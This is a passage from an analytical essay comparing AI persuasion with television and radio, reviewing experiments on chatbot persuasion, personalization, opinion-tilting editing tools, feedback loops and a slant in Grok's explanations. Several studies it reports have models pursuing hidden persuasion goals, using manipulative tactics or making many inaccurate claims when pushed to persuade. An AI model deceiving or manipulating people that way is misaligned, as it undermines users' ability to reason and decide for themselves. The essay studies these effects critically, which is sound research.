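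The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 81.2% comes from comparing GPT-4 with people and the 0.43 points from comparing a personalized model with an unpersonalized one. Personalized GPT-4 also did better than plain GPT-4 in the debates, but the difference was barely statistically significant. There were 150 debates for each of the four kinds of opponent, too few to detect a gain as small as 0.43 points, and small studies tend to overestimate the effects they do detect. The format may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, while the models in the larger study could make many arguments. Knowing which argument will suit a listener is more useful when the model can make only one. Neither study tested this explanation.

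Other experiments also disagree about whether personalization makes messages more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages fitted to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals fitted to the wrong sort of person did consistently worse than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as divided. There is also little of it, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study among those it reviewed that had explicitly personalized its messages.

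The 0.43 points measures only the effect of giving the model information about a participant in advance, on top of what she reveals in the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The unpersonalized models knew nothing about participants at the start, but they could respond to what each one said. For example, a woman who opposes a new housing estate because of the traffic will say so, and the model can reply about traffic without knowing her age or party.

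The experiment also did not test what happens as a model learns more about a person over time. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and Claude now store memories of their users and draw on them in later answers. After two years of conversations, an assistant may have a record of a woman's quarrels with her mother, the argument that persuaded her to change jobs, and the moods in which she makes decisions. It could bring up having a second child when she is receptive. She would also have had two years to learn how reliable its advice is, and might trust it more than she would a stranger.

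No one knows whether any of this would make the assistant much more persuasive. Experience with older media suggests that persistence alone achieves little. In *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of fears about AI and elections, Simon and Altay (2025) cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. But unlike those advertisements, an assistant with a memory can take account of what a person has already said to it.

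If personalization adds only half a point, it would hardly matter to the outcome test, since people would end up with nearly the same opinions either way. It would still matter to the control test. If a chatbot gives a thousand couples a thousand different arguments for having only one child, a critic who wants to answer them has no text to quote, and no couple knows what the others heard. The philosophical paper that called AI's influence "more potent, but less public" may be wrong that it is more potent, at least where stored data is concerned, but right that it is less public.

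Whether personalization passes the process test depends largely on what the person knows. The woman may be glad that the assistant remembers her mother when she asks it for advice. If it uses the same memory to promote a view its maker prefers, she may reject the advice once she finds out. In that case the influence was covert in Colburn's sense, because it worked only while she was unaware of it. Personalization can do better on the endorsement test, since an argument that starts from what she already cares about is easier for her to accept on reflection than one written for everybody.

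### What conversation adds

Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger effect of conversation. Some participants talked with a model, while others read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Conversation moved opinion about ten points, compared with about seven for the message. The difference was 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5, which made conversation 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively.

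Part of this gain may come from extra time rather than interaction. A person can read 200 words in about a minute, so the people who talked with the model received far more material and paid attention for longer. Argyle and colleagues also tested interaction and found that it was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,782 people who had discussed a UK policy with an AI system or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero.

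Most of the effect of these conversations did not last, so it does not count as value change. But a conversation of about fourteen minutes still had a small effect after ten months, whereas television influenced its viewers over years. It is fairer to compare the conversation with a single episode of a novela, and La Ferrara and colleagues never claimed that one episode changed anybody's idea of a family. The 2026 study did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, leaving that to future research.

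### Facts in quantity

AI conversations most likely persuade people through the amount of information they contain. In the 2025 experiments, researchers gave the models one of eight instructions on how to argue. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion 8.34 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it 10.60. Moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, both did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

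The 2026 experiments tested this explanation by pitting AI against skilled arguers, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinion 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. The AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it no longer had a lead over the debaters, who had since received coaching.

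Models are less accurate when they make more claims. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

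The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Listeners could hardly tell, however, when they were being misled. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

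Chatbots in these experiments persuaded people by giving reasons, whereas the openly stated lessons in *New Dawn* had almost no effect. This counts in the chatbots' favour under the process test, because a person can check or dispute a claim, but a heroine having one child is not a claim anyone can refute.

It also suggests that much of the change was in factual belief. If a chatbot persuades a woman not to have a third child by telling her that childcare costs twice what it really does, it has misled her without changing her values, and she would probably not endorse her decision if she learned of the mistake.

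The right to check claims also helps people less when there are 37 of them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long and rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade quickly, yet the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. So people may have considered the arguments more carefully than one would expect at that speed, though the study can't establish that.

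### A comparison with campaign advertising

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian election or the 2025 Polish election. The conversations shifted preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. That is a modest standard, since political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

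Facts mattered here too, as evidence about policy persuaded voters more than arguments about the candidates' personal qualities, according to the Japanese press release from Nature Asia (2025). The same release reports that the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Errors that lean one way are a bigger problem for the control test than random errors, which tend to cancel out across a population. A lean can move public opinion without anyone having decided to move it.

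According to the English release from Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They were therefore more aware of the influence than viewers of *Shuga*, few of whom recognised domestic violence as a theme. They had also agreed to take part, whereas most people ignore most advertisements, so the comparison overstates how persuasive conversation would be in a real election.

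Advertising is the wrong precedent for judging value change. An advertisement includes a request to its viewers within thirty seconds, which the novelas never did. If a chatbot persuades people better than an advertisement does, that is evidence that conversation is a strong form of open persuasion, but it remains uncertain whether a chatbot could change what people want from family life, as Globo may have done.

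### Manipulation and its results

Akbulut and other researchers at Google DeepMind studied manipulation, a kind of influence that is not open. They define it as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by inventing a deadline. In Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they separate process harm from outcome harm. An attempt at manipulation causes process harm even if it fails, because it disregards the person's ability to decide for herself. It causes outcome harm if she then believes or does something that is bad for her. This distinction closely matches the one between the process test and the outcome test.

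The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For half of this second group, the model also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. For the rest, it had only the goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

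On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed opinions more often than the cards, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other people and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear when it was already failing to persuade.

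For the parity argument, this means that a chatbot's success in changing people's minds doesn't show that it manipulated them. Nor are manipulative tactics excused if they add nothing to persuasion, because process harm doesn't depend on success. Both versions also concealed the model's goal, so even the better-behaved one would do badly on any process test that requires people to know the purpose of an influence.

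Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the public policy study, for example, Indian participants strengthened their existing views less often but were more willing to sign a petition or donate. The media precedents come largely from Brazil, India, Rwanda and Nigeria, and most of the AI experiments took place in Britain or the United States. A parity argument that relies on both assumes that the difference in audience doesn't matter, and these findings give reason to doubt that assumption.

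People are somewhat protected if they know that a chatbot has a slant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to argue people out of misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. Merely knowing that the other party is an AI seems to help less. In debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, people who believed they were facing an AI agreed with their opponent more than people who believed they were facing a person, though agreeing may have led them to guess that the opponent was an AI. So a rule that AI systems must identify themselves as AI would probably protect users less than a rule that they must disclose what they are trying to achieve.

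### Characters and companions

Television viewers can form one-sided attachments to characters, which media researchers call parasocial bonds. These bonds can affect viewers' lives, as with the Brazilian parents who named their children after novela characters. An AI companion, an app designed to act as a friend or partner, makes the bond seem mutual because it answers, remembers and asks how the user's day went. Simon and Altay list such relationships among six common fears about AI and elections, since users who form them might be easier to persuade or manipulate.

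The evidence on companions consists mostly of surveys, and the ones from Elon University and Utah did not measure whether companions had changed what their users value. The persuasion experiments do not show this either. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need study. In the contest with debaters, the persuaders and listeners were strangers to each other, and the researchers caution that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective.

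Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that warmth is what persuades. *Sensed but Not Told* describes two experiments that varied how emotional a chatbot's language was, or what personality it expressed, while it asked for charitable donations. This affected users' trust and sense of empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. In the Hackenburg and colleagues contest, the slowed-down AI seemed more human but was less persuasive. Viewers who identified with the heroine of *Shuga* were also no less tolerant of violence. But all of these people had known the chatbot or the character only briefly, and fourteen minutes is too short to form much of an attachment.

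Conversation with an AI companion has a mixed effect on the process test. A viewer who disliked a novela's childless heroines could only switch it off, whereas a companion's user can object, ask for reasons or tell it to drop the subject. But a companion is harder to leave, because it has no set end, while a novela finishes after some months. A lonely person may also feel that deleting a companion means abandoning someone.

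The endorsement test is harder to apply to AI companions than to television. Suppose a man talks to his companion every evening and over a year comes to care less about marrying. To decide whether he approves of the change, he would have to reflect on it, and he does most of his reflecting with the companion. The companion that influenced his values would then also influence his judgment of the change. Television viewers usually reflected with other people, such as a sister or a neighbour.

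### Priests, canvassers and friends

Defenders of AI can reply that influence has always been personal and interactive. A priest who has heard a woman's confession for thirty years knows more about her than any chatbot does, and may well have advised her on how many children to have. A canvasser adjusts what he says to whoever opens the door. Friends know each other well and adjust what they say too. If these kinds of influence are legitimate, neither personalization nor conversation can make AI's influence illegitimate, and AI is new only in combining them with the reach of a mass medium in one system.

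The experiments partly support this reply. When limited to human length and speed, AI persuaded about as well as trained people did. At its own speed it did far better, in fundraising as well as in argument. Eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with an AI system to raise money for Save the Children from people who had received a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers' earlier conversations nor the AI's had a detectable effect on donations.

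Scale makes the larger difference. The canvassers who argued about policy in the same research had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, while hundreds of millions of people now talk with chatbots every week. Things that are harmless apart can be harmful together, though a defender may say that multiplying something acceptable cannot make it unacceptable. Neighbours have always noticed who comes home late, and newspapers have always reached whole cities, yet few people would accept a newspaper that printed everyone's comings and goings. Likewise, judging priests and television separately does not settle how to judge a medium that combines the features of both.

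Yet the combination is not entirely new. The Catholic Church has long had one doctrine on contraception and thousands of priests who could explain it to each parishioner in private. Brazil's fertility fell steeply while the Church taught against contraception, so personal influence on a large scale can fail. But many people object to the Church's influence on family life, which makes it an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to reassure the public about AI.

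The comparison also helps explain why a village priest's influence was tolerable, where it was. His parishioners knew what the Church wanted of them and could see how he lived. A doctor or schoolteacher might contradict him, and he could quietly depart from his bishop's instructions when a family's circumstances called for it. A user usually knows much less about what a chatbot's maker wants, and people who consult the same model may all receive the same bias. Neither problem is inherent in personalization or conversation. A company could publish the aims it gives its system, and users could consult systems from different makers.

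### The programme everyone had seen

A television audience saw the same broadcast at the same time. The next morning, neighbours could argue about whether a heroine had been right to leave her husband, and people who disliked her example could say so to others who had seen the programme.

Two sisters who each ask a chatbot whether to have another child may receive different answers, and neither will know what the other was told. If they later disagree, they have no programme they both watched to argue about, and an AI system may even edit the messages in which they discuss it. Each sister can question the chatbot more closely than any viewer could question a novela, so each may be better off under the process test. But their society has lost a way of noticing and contesting the influence, which the control test requires it to be able to do.

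The loss also makes research harder. La Ferrara and colleagues could go through decades of novelas and count the childless heroines. Nobody outside the companies can do the same for private conversations unless users or companies hand them over, and there are good reasons not to. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts from their experiments and withheld the rest, because many contained personal data and because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

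Shared programmes were also dangerous. Hate radio in Rwanda was probably powerful partly because listeners felt that others were hearing it too, an impression that a private conversation is less suited to creating. A chatbot also lets people reply, which addresses part of Horkheimer and Adorno's complaint about radio.

Chatbots do not always answer in private, either. Social media users now bring them into public political arguments, where everyone can read and dispute the answers. The two sisters could also show each other their conversations, but they would first have to suspect that the answers differed.

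## Comparing the feedback loops and who stays in control

When the two sisters ask a chatbot whether to have another child, influence runs in both directions. If the chatbot's maker trains a later version on their conversations, or on what they go on to write online, the sisters help shape the answers other people get. In this feedback loop, people's responses shape the next messages, which in turn shape people. Newspapers and broadcasters had feedback loops too, so a defender of the parity argument can say that AI only speeds up an old process. The control test depends on whether that is true, because a society corrects its media largely through these loops.

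### How audiences influenced the older media

Suppose the heroine of a novela leaves her husband and many viewers dislike it. Some change channels, the ratings (estimates of how many people watch a programme) fall, and the network asks the writers to reunite the couple. Commercial broadcasters sell their viewers' attention to advertisers, so their programmes cannot stray far from what viewers will tolerate.

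Ratings show only that people are watching. A woman who admires the heroine counts the same as one who watches to complain about her. Viewers can also punish a network only if they have another one to switch to, and in the 1970s many Brazilians did not.

A reader can explain her objections in a letter to a newspaper. If the editor prints it, thousands of other readers learn that somebody objects, and some of them may write in too. But the editor chooses which letters to print, and people who write to newspapers are not typical readers.

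Audiences also influenced the media because writers came from them. A scriptwriter had relatives and neighbours who saw the programme, and she could refuse to write a scene that struck her as cruel. The Rwandans who wrote *New Dawn* knew which proverbs villagers would recognise. This influence works even if nobody measures the audience's response, but it guarantees little, since RTLM, which incited the 1994 genocide, was also a Rwandan station.

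These loops were slow and often weak. But they needed people at every point, because somebody had to write the script, decide to broadcast it, watch it and talk about it the next day.

### AI in place of people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need for people has protected human interests more than people notice, because no society has ever been without it. They treat culture as a collection of beliefs, practices, values and works of art that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. Yet even a harmful practice needs people to carry it on, and one that ruins its community tends to disappear with it, which sets a rough limit on how badly a culture can treat its members. People also steer culture on purpose, for example through schools, criticism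 and decisions about what to publish.

The printing press changed how culture spread, the video camera how people created it, and web analytics how they tracked it, but a person still had to have the idea and think it worth passing on. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in all these roles. One system could write a story, another choose who sees it, and a third summarise it for people who never read the original. The story and the summary could then enter the training data of the next model.

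They expect people to welcome much of this. Few of us have friends with unlimited patience, but an AI companion can offer it at any hour. Songs and pictures made by AI are cheap and can be tailored to each user's taste. Once much of our conversation and entertainment runs through AI, a person who abstains loses company. Societies have had decades to learn caution about spam and online radicalisation, but little time to learn it about convincing artificial friends.

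Kulveit and colleagues give an example of an idea that spread because AI reproduced it easily. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and a single example doesn't show how common this kind of spread is.

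Speed is the other concern. AI systems could test many versions of a message and keep the ones that hold attention best. A political narrative or a conspiracy theory might then spread faster than people could learn to resist it.

Human culture could flourish while mattering less and less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people than before, while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues grant that this is not obviously bad in itself. They object that people would be much less able to steer, so the argument belongs mainly under the control test.

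Kulveit and colleagues rely on a contrast with the past that several writers would dispute. If Robin Hanson is right about cultural drift, little was weeding out harmful values even in the age of television, and AI changes less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. That supports premise 3 of the parity argument, the claim that the two cases are alike. But it also makes the precedent look worse, so the likeness could just as easily be a reason to condemn both.

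Horkheimer and Adorno would object that audiences never steered commercial culture, since the industry created the wants it served. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture forms people's preferences, and they note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have made little sense to most earlier societies. But they reply that we can still study how different cultural patterns affect people's welfare. This is reasonable, but it means their argument needs some version of the outcome test after all.

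A third doubt is that as long as companies earn their income from human attention, an AI film studio that bores its audience will lose money, just as Globo would have. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems will make up a growing share of the audience. If people let assistants read, select and summarise for them, writers have reason to tailor their work to the assistants, much as people who post videos already do for recommendation algorithms. The two sides disagree about how much of the human audience's response will still reach whoever makes the culture.

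### Editing tools that tilt what people write

AI can influence what people pass on to each other even when it only edits their words. Social media companies have offered tools that polish a user's post before she shares it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how such tools affect the opinion a post expresses.

Nine language models from five families received human-written arguments and Twitter posts on contested topics, including abortion, feminism and the death penalty. The models were told to draft a post from the argument or improve the existing post, keeping the writer's voice and meaning. A set of classifiers, programs that sort texts by the side they take, scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the tilt is the difference between the scores before and after.

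Most models tilted posts on most topics, usually in the same direction as each other. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the university's summary, reports that the models favoured gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism and pushed against atheism and the death penalty. Simple exaggeration would not produce this pattern, because the sample was balanced between the two sides and making posts more forceful would push each side further out.

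A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to the tilt of its edits. The two were only moderately correlated (0.41), and on atheism the models gave favourable answers when asked directly but tended to edit posts against it. Someone who vetted a writing tool by asking for its views could therefore miss the tilt.

The classifiers agreed with human labels on about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments, so some individual scores are wrong. No real users took part, and users might reject an edit that overstates their view. To allow for this, Tsirtsis and colleagues looked mainly at edits that stayed on the writer's side of the question, and got similar results without that restriction.

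### How a small tilt grows

To find out what happens when many people use such a tool, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of opinion that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. People in this model have a starting view that they never wholly give up. In each round they combine it with what they hear from others:

new opinion = λ × own starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the messages received

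Here λ is the weight that people place on their own starting view. The AI sits between writer and reader and changes each message:

message received = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The number m measures how much of the writer's opinion remains after the edit. The number ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it would leave unchanged.

Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, exactly undecided, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. These values are invented to show how the model works. It then runs as follows:

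1. People write what they think, and the AI moves each message to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53.
2. Readers combine this with their starting view and arrive at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524.
3. They now write from 0.524. The AI moves these messages to about 0.552, and readers arrive at 0.541.
4. The next round brings them to 0.554. The steps get smaller, and opinion settles at the value x for which x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08). The solution is 0.164 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.59.

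A single edit moves a message by 0.03, but opinion ends up 0.086 higher, almost three times as far. The AI edits every round of messages, including those already influenced by earlier edits, and only the 20% weight on people's starting views counteracts the shift.

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general version. If everyone has the same λ and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the long-run shift in average opinion is the average one-off edit multiplied by

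(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.9. It shrinks as people hold more firmly to their own views. With m = 0.9, it falls below 1 once λ passes about 0.47, and at λ = 0.5 the population would move by only 0.027, less than one edit moves a message. So amplification happens only when people take most of their opinion from others.

The researchers then ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits modelled on what Gemma did to the posts. Only some of the simulated users had the AI edit what they wrote. On abortion, average opinion began on the "against" side and became more favourable as the share of AI users rose. Across the settings they tried, the long-run shift was at most 8.9 times as large as the average one-off edit. The researchers assumed everything except the network and the edits, including the users'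 randomly drawn opinions and the averaging rule by which those opinions changed. The model also does not distinguish values from factual beliefs. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users.

### A broadcaster with the same equation

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion who influences everyone. Apart from the invisibility, this would also describe a broadcaster. Suppose nobody edits messages, but a television station takes a fixed position of 0.8 and gets a tenth of the weight that people give to opinions other than their own. They then hear 0.9 × their neighbours' opinion + 0.1 × 0.8. This is the same equation, and opinion again settles at about 0.59.

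Models of this kind do treat older media in this way. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) represents television and newspapers as outside sources with fixed opinions. This supports the parity argument. A slanted television station's influence also grows through a network, so such growth is no reason to think AI editing is worse. Any difference must come from something the equation leaves out, most likely whether people can see the influence, whether they can get away from it, and whether it responds to them.

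Viewers of a slanted station know who is speaking and can allow for the slant, but a post slanted by an editing tool still appears under a friend's name. A woman who notices that her friends' posts have become warmer towards some cause will naturally conclude that her friends have changed their minds. *New Dawn* worked in Rwanda mainly by changing listeners' sense of what people like them do and ought to do, and edits that misrepresent what friends think affect that same sense.

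An editing tool's influence is also harder to escape than a station's. If one viewer stops watching the station and listens only to her neighbours, her opinion settles at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.586, or about 0.57, so she avoids a fifth of the shift. The rest still reaches her through neighbours who watch, much as RTLM's influence reached Rwandan villages that had no signal. If one user gives up the editing tool, her opinion stays at 0.59, because it depends on what other people's tools do to the messages she reads, and she would have to stop reading her friends' posts to avoid the shift.

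Out and colleagues make the case for responsiveness by comparing a media source that never changes its opinion with one that updates like everybody else. Suppose 10,000 people have an average opinion of 0.4, and each gives equal weight to her own starting view, each of nine contacts and a media source starting at 0.6. The average opinion rises to 0.5 if the source never moves, but cannot rise above 0.40006 if the source updates as its audience does. Out and colleagues conclude that the media need public scrutiny and peer pressure to keep them from biasing the public.

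A station that watches its ratings falls somewhere between these two cases, but following an audience is not always harmless, because the source with the larger reach can still shift public opinion. In another version of the model, two opposed sources adjust their positions after each period, one to 50% above the audience's current average and the other to 50% below. People start each period with the opinion they held at the end of the last one. If the first source reaches 60% of the public and the second 40%, with the weights as before, average opinion rises by 5% in each period and passes two thirds after eleven periods.

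### Retraining on people the AI has influenced

In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, the AI never changes, but real developers keep training new versions, partly on text people wrote after using the old ones. A simple extension, which is not theirs, moves the AI's neutral point a fraction g of the way towards the current average opinion after each round. A high g means the AI adjusts quickly to the public, and g = 0 gives the original model.

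The result depends on whether people keep fixed views of their own. The table shows where opinion settles if it starts at 0.5 and the AI's neutral point starts at 0.8, with m = 0.9 as before.

| The AI's neutral point | People give their starting view a weight of 0.2 | People keep no fixed view |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves (g = 0) | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Moves 1% of the way each round (g = 0.01) | 0.50, after a peak near 0.58 | 0.77 |
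| Moves 10% of the way each round (g = 0.1) | 0.50, after a peak near 0.55 | 0.65 |

If people keep some attachment to their starting view, opinion eventually returns to 0.5 however slowly the AI adjusts. The system can settle only when the AI's neutral point equals average opinion, because the AI then stops pushing anyone and people's original views bring them back. But the return can take a long time. After the peak, the excess halves about every eleven rounds with g = 0.1 and about every 98 rounds with g = 0.01. A round has no set length in the model, so it could be a day or a year.

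If people keep no fixed view, nothing pulls public opinion back to where it started. In each round, public opinion moves a tenth of the way toward the AI, and the AI moves a fraction g of the way toward public opinion. Where they meet depends on their relative speeds. With g = 0.1, they move equally fast and meet halfway, at 0.65. With g = 0.01, the public moves ten times as fast as the AI, so it covers ten elevenths of the original gap and ends at about 0.77.

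The assumption about fixed views therefore matters more than the rate of retraining. Some attachment to earlier views is the more realistic assumption for adults over a few years. It is less realistic over several generations, because children start from whatever the adults around them now think rather than from where their grandparents started.

Once opinion has settled at 0.65, nobody can detect the influence without a record of what people thought beforehand. An auditor who compared the AI's answers with a survey of the public would find a perfect match. People would say that the AI understood them and that they were content with their values, so the change would pass the endorsement test.

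Undoing the change would also be hard. If the developer learned of it and reset the AI's neutral point to 0.5, then with g = 0.1 the AI and the public would again meet halfway, at 0.575. Withdrawing the tool would leave opinion at 0.65. Withdrawal would work much better if people had kept some attachment to their starting views, since opinion would then lose a fifth of its remaining excess in every round without the tool. Withdrawal is a realistic case, as LinkedIn withdrew its post-improvement feature in 2026, after people had used it for more than two years.

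Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a similar loop in which people also keep no fixed views, but they seem to reach the opposite conclusion about speed. They find that fast adjustment does harm, whereas in the table faster adjustment keeps opinion closer to where it began.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people each receive one imperfect clue to some unknown quantity, then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts. An AI system also averages the population's beliefs, blends the result with its own previous output and feeds it back to everyone. They measure success by how close the final consensus comes to the average of all the original clues. If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data improve on a society without AI in every setting they allow for. If it updates too quickly, they find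 no range of weights that does so reliably. People mostly listen to their own group, so a large group's clues already count for too much, and a fast AI absorbs this distortion and feeds it back.

The two results are compatible because they assume different starting points for the AI. In the table it starts with a slant of its own, which quick retraining gradually removes. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues it starts from the population's own beliefs, and quick retraining only makes it copy the population's distortions more closely. A real chatbot could have both problems, so neither fast nor slow retraining is safe in general. Their standard also fits facts better than values. A population can be wrong about the average clue, but there is no agreed true answer to how many children a family should have.

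Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one AI system that serves everybody with several local ones, each trained on people who know about a particular place or topic. The local systems improved learning in all the settings considered, and replacing them with a single global one made learning worse on at least one topic. They give local newspapers as an example of a local system. This is a reason not to treat a chatbot that serves a whole country as simply the successor to its local press.

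### Whether people are becoming more alike

The table shows only averages, and an average can return to 0.5 even as the disagreement around it disappears. Losing that disagreement would matter for lock-in, in which a society's values can hardly change because the feedback loop keeps reinforcing them. Correcting a mistake usually starts with a minority who think differently, so a society without such minorities would be less likely to correct itself.

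Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, show how this could happen even if people hold on to their own views. In their model, a platform predicts what each person thinks and shows them content to match. People then talk to each other, and the platform updates its predictions from what they now say. The more susceptible people are to the platform, the less their final opinions differ. When susceptibility is very high, the whole population approaches agreement, though the same people would have gone on disagreeing without the platform.

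The platform also spreads opinions to people they would not otherwise reach. Suppose a man never listens to his neighbours, and the platform has no data on him. It guesses his views from theirs and shows him what they would like, so their opinions influence him anyway. A recommender that only picks what a person is likely to click on next can have this effect, even if nobody designed it to make people agree.

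These results are theorems and simulations, and full agreement appears only in the extreme case. Experiments with real language models are more mixed. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained models in such a loop on three tasks. What the paper calls preference bias grew, while disparate bias shrank. The researchers used an artificial setting because companies do not release data on how their users' preferences change.

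The evidence on people is more about how they express themselves than what they value. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser, who found that generative AI made individual writers' stories more creative but made different writers' stories more alike. They also cite Yakura and colleagues, who found that people's language changed after large language models came into wide use.

These findings are weak evidence about values, since two people can use the same phrases and still disagree about abortion. Older media influenced expression too, and the names that Brazilian parents took from novelas were also weak evidence of what the parents valued. The findings do suggest that people absorb patterns from AI without being asked to. It is not yet known whether their values change as well, and finding out would take surveys over many years.

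### Who sets the direction

The loop does not have to narrow opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment in which 711 Americans discussed a controversial topic in small online chat groups. They talked for four three-minute rounds and could change groups as they went. Some received AI suggestions for what to write based on their own position, while others received suggestions that also took account of the rest of the group's views.

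When the AI's suggestions reflected only the user's position, groups remained about as segregated by opinion as before. When the suggestions took in other people's views, segregation fell significantly. Many participants used few or none of the suggestions, but the conversations became more positive, which helped groups of people who disagreed stay together. Simply instructing people to write in the same considerate way had no detectable effect on segregation. A half-hour experiment cannot show what would happen over years, and the researchers measured who talked to whom, not what anyone valued. Still, the results are evidence that AI used in conversations between people need not make them more alike or drive them apart, and that its effect depends a good deal on its design.

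That moves the question of control to whoever chooses the design. Tsirtsis and colleagues provide a small but clear example in their study of "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok adds background to a post. They recreated the feature from instructions X had published and tested it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. For posts in favour, 35% of Grok's statements supported the writer's position and 10% opposed it. For posts against, more than half supported the writer's position and 4% opposed it.

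The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only the one telling Grok to be truthful, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", made a significant difference to the imbalance. Without it, the measured bias was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered a single topic, and another language model judged which side each statement supported, so the result may not extend to everything Grok explains.

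By the control test, this case is partly reassuring. Outsiders noticed the slant and could find its source because X had published its instructions. The company could also remove the slant by deleting a sentence, while a television network that wanted to change its outlook would have to persuade or replace many writers. But one person could add such a sentence in an afternoon, and no scriptwriter could refuse. If a company kept its instructions secret, users would have no programme schedule or printed page to check for the change.

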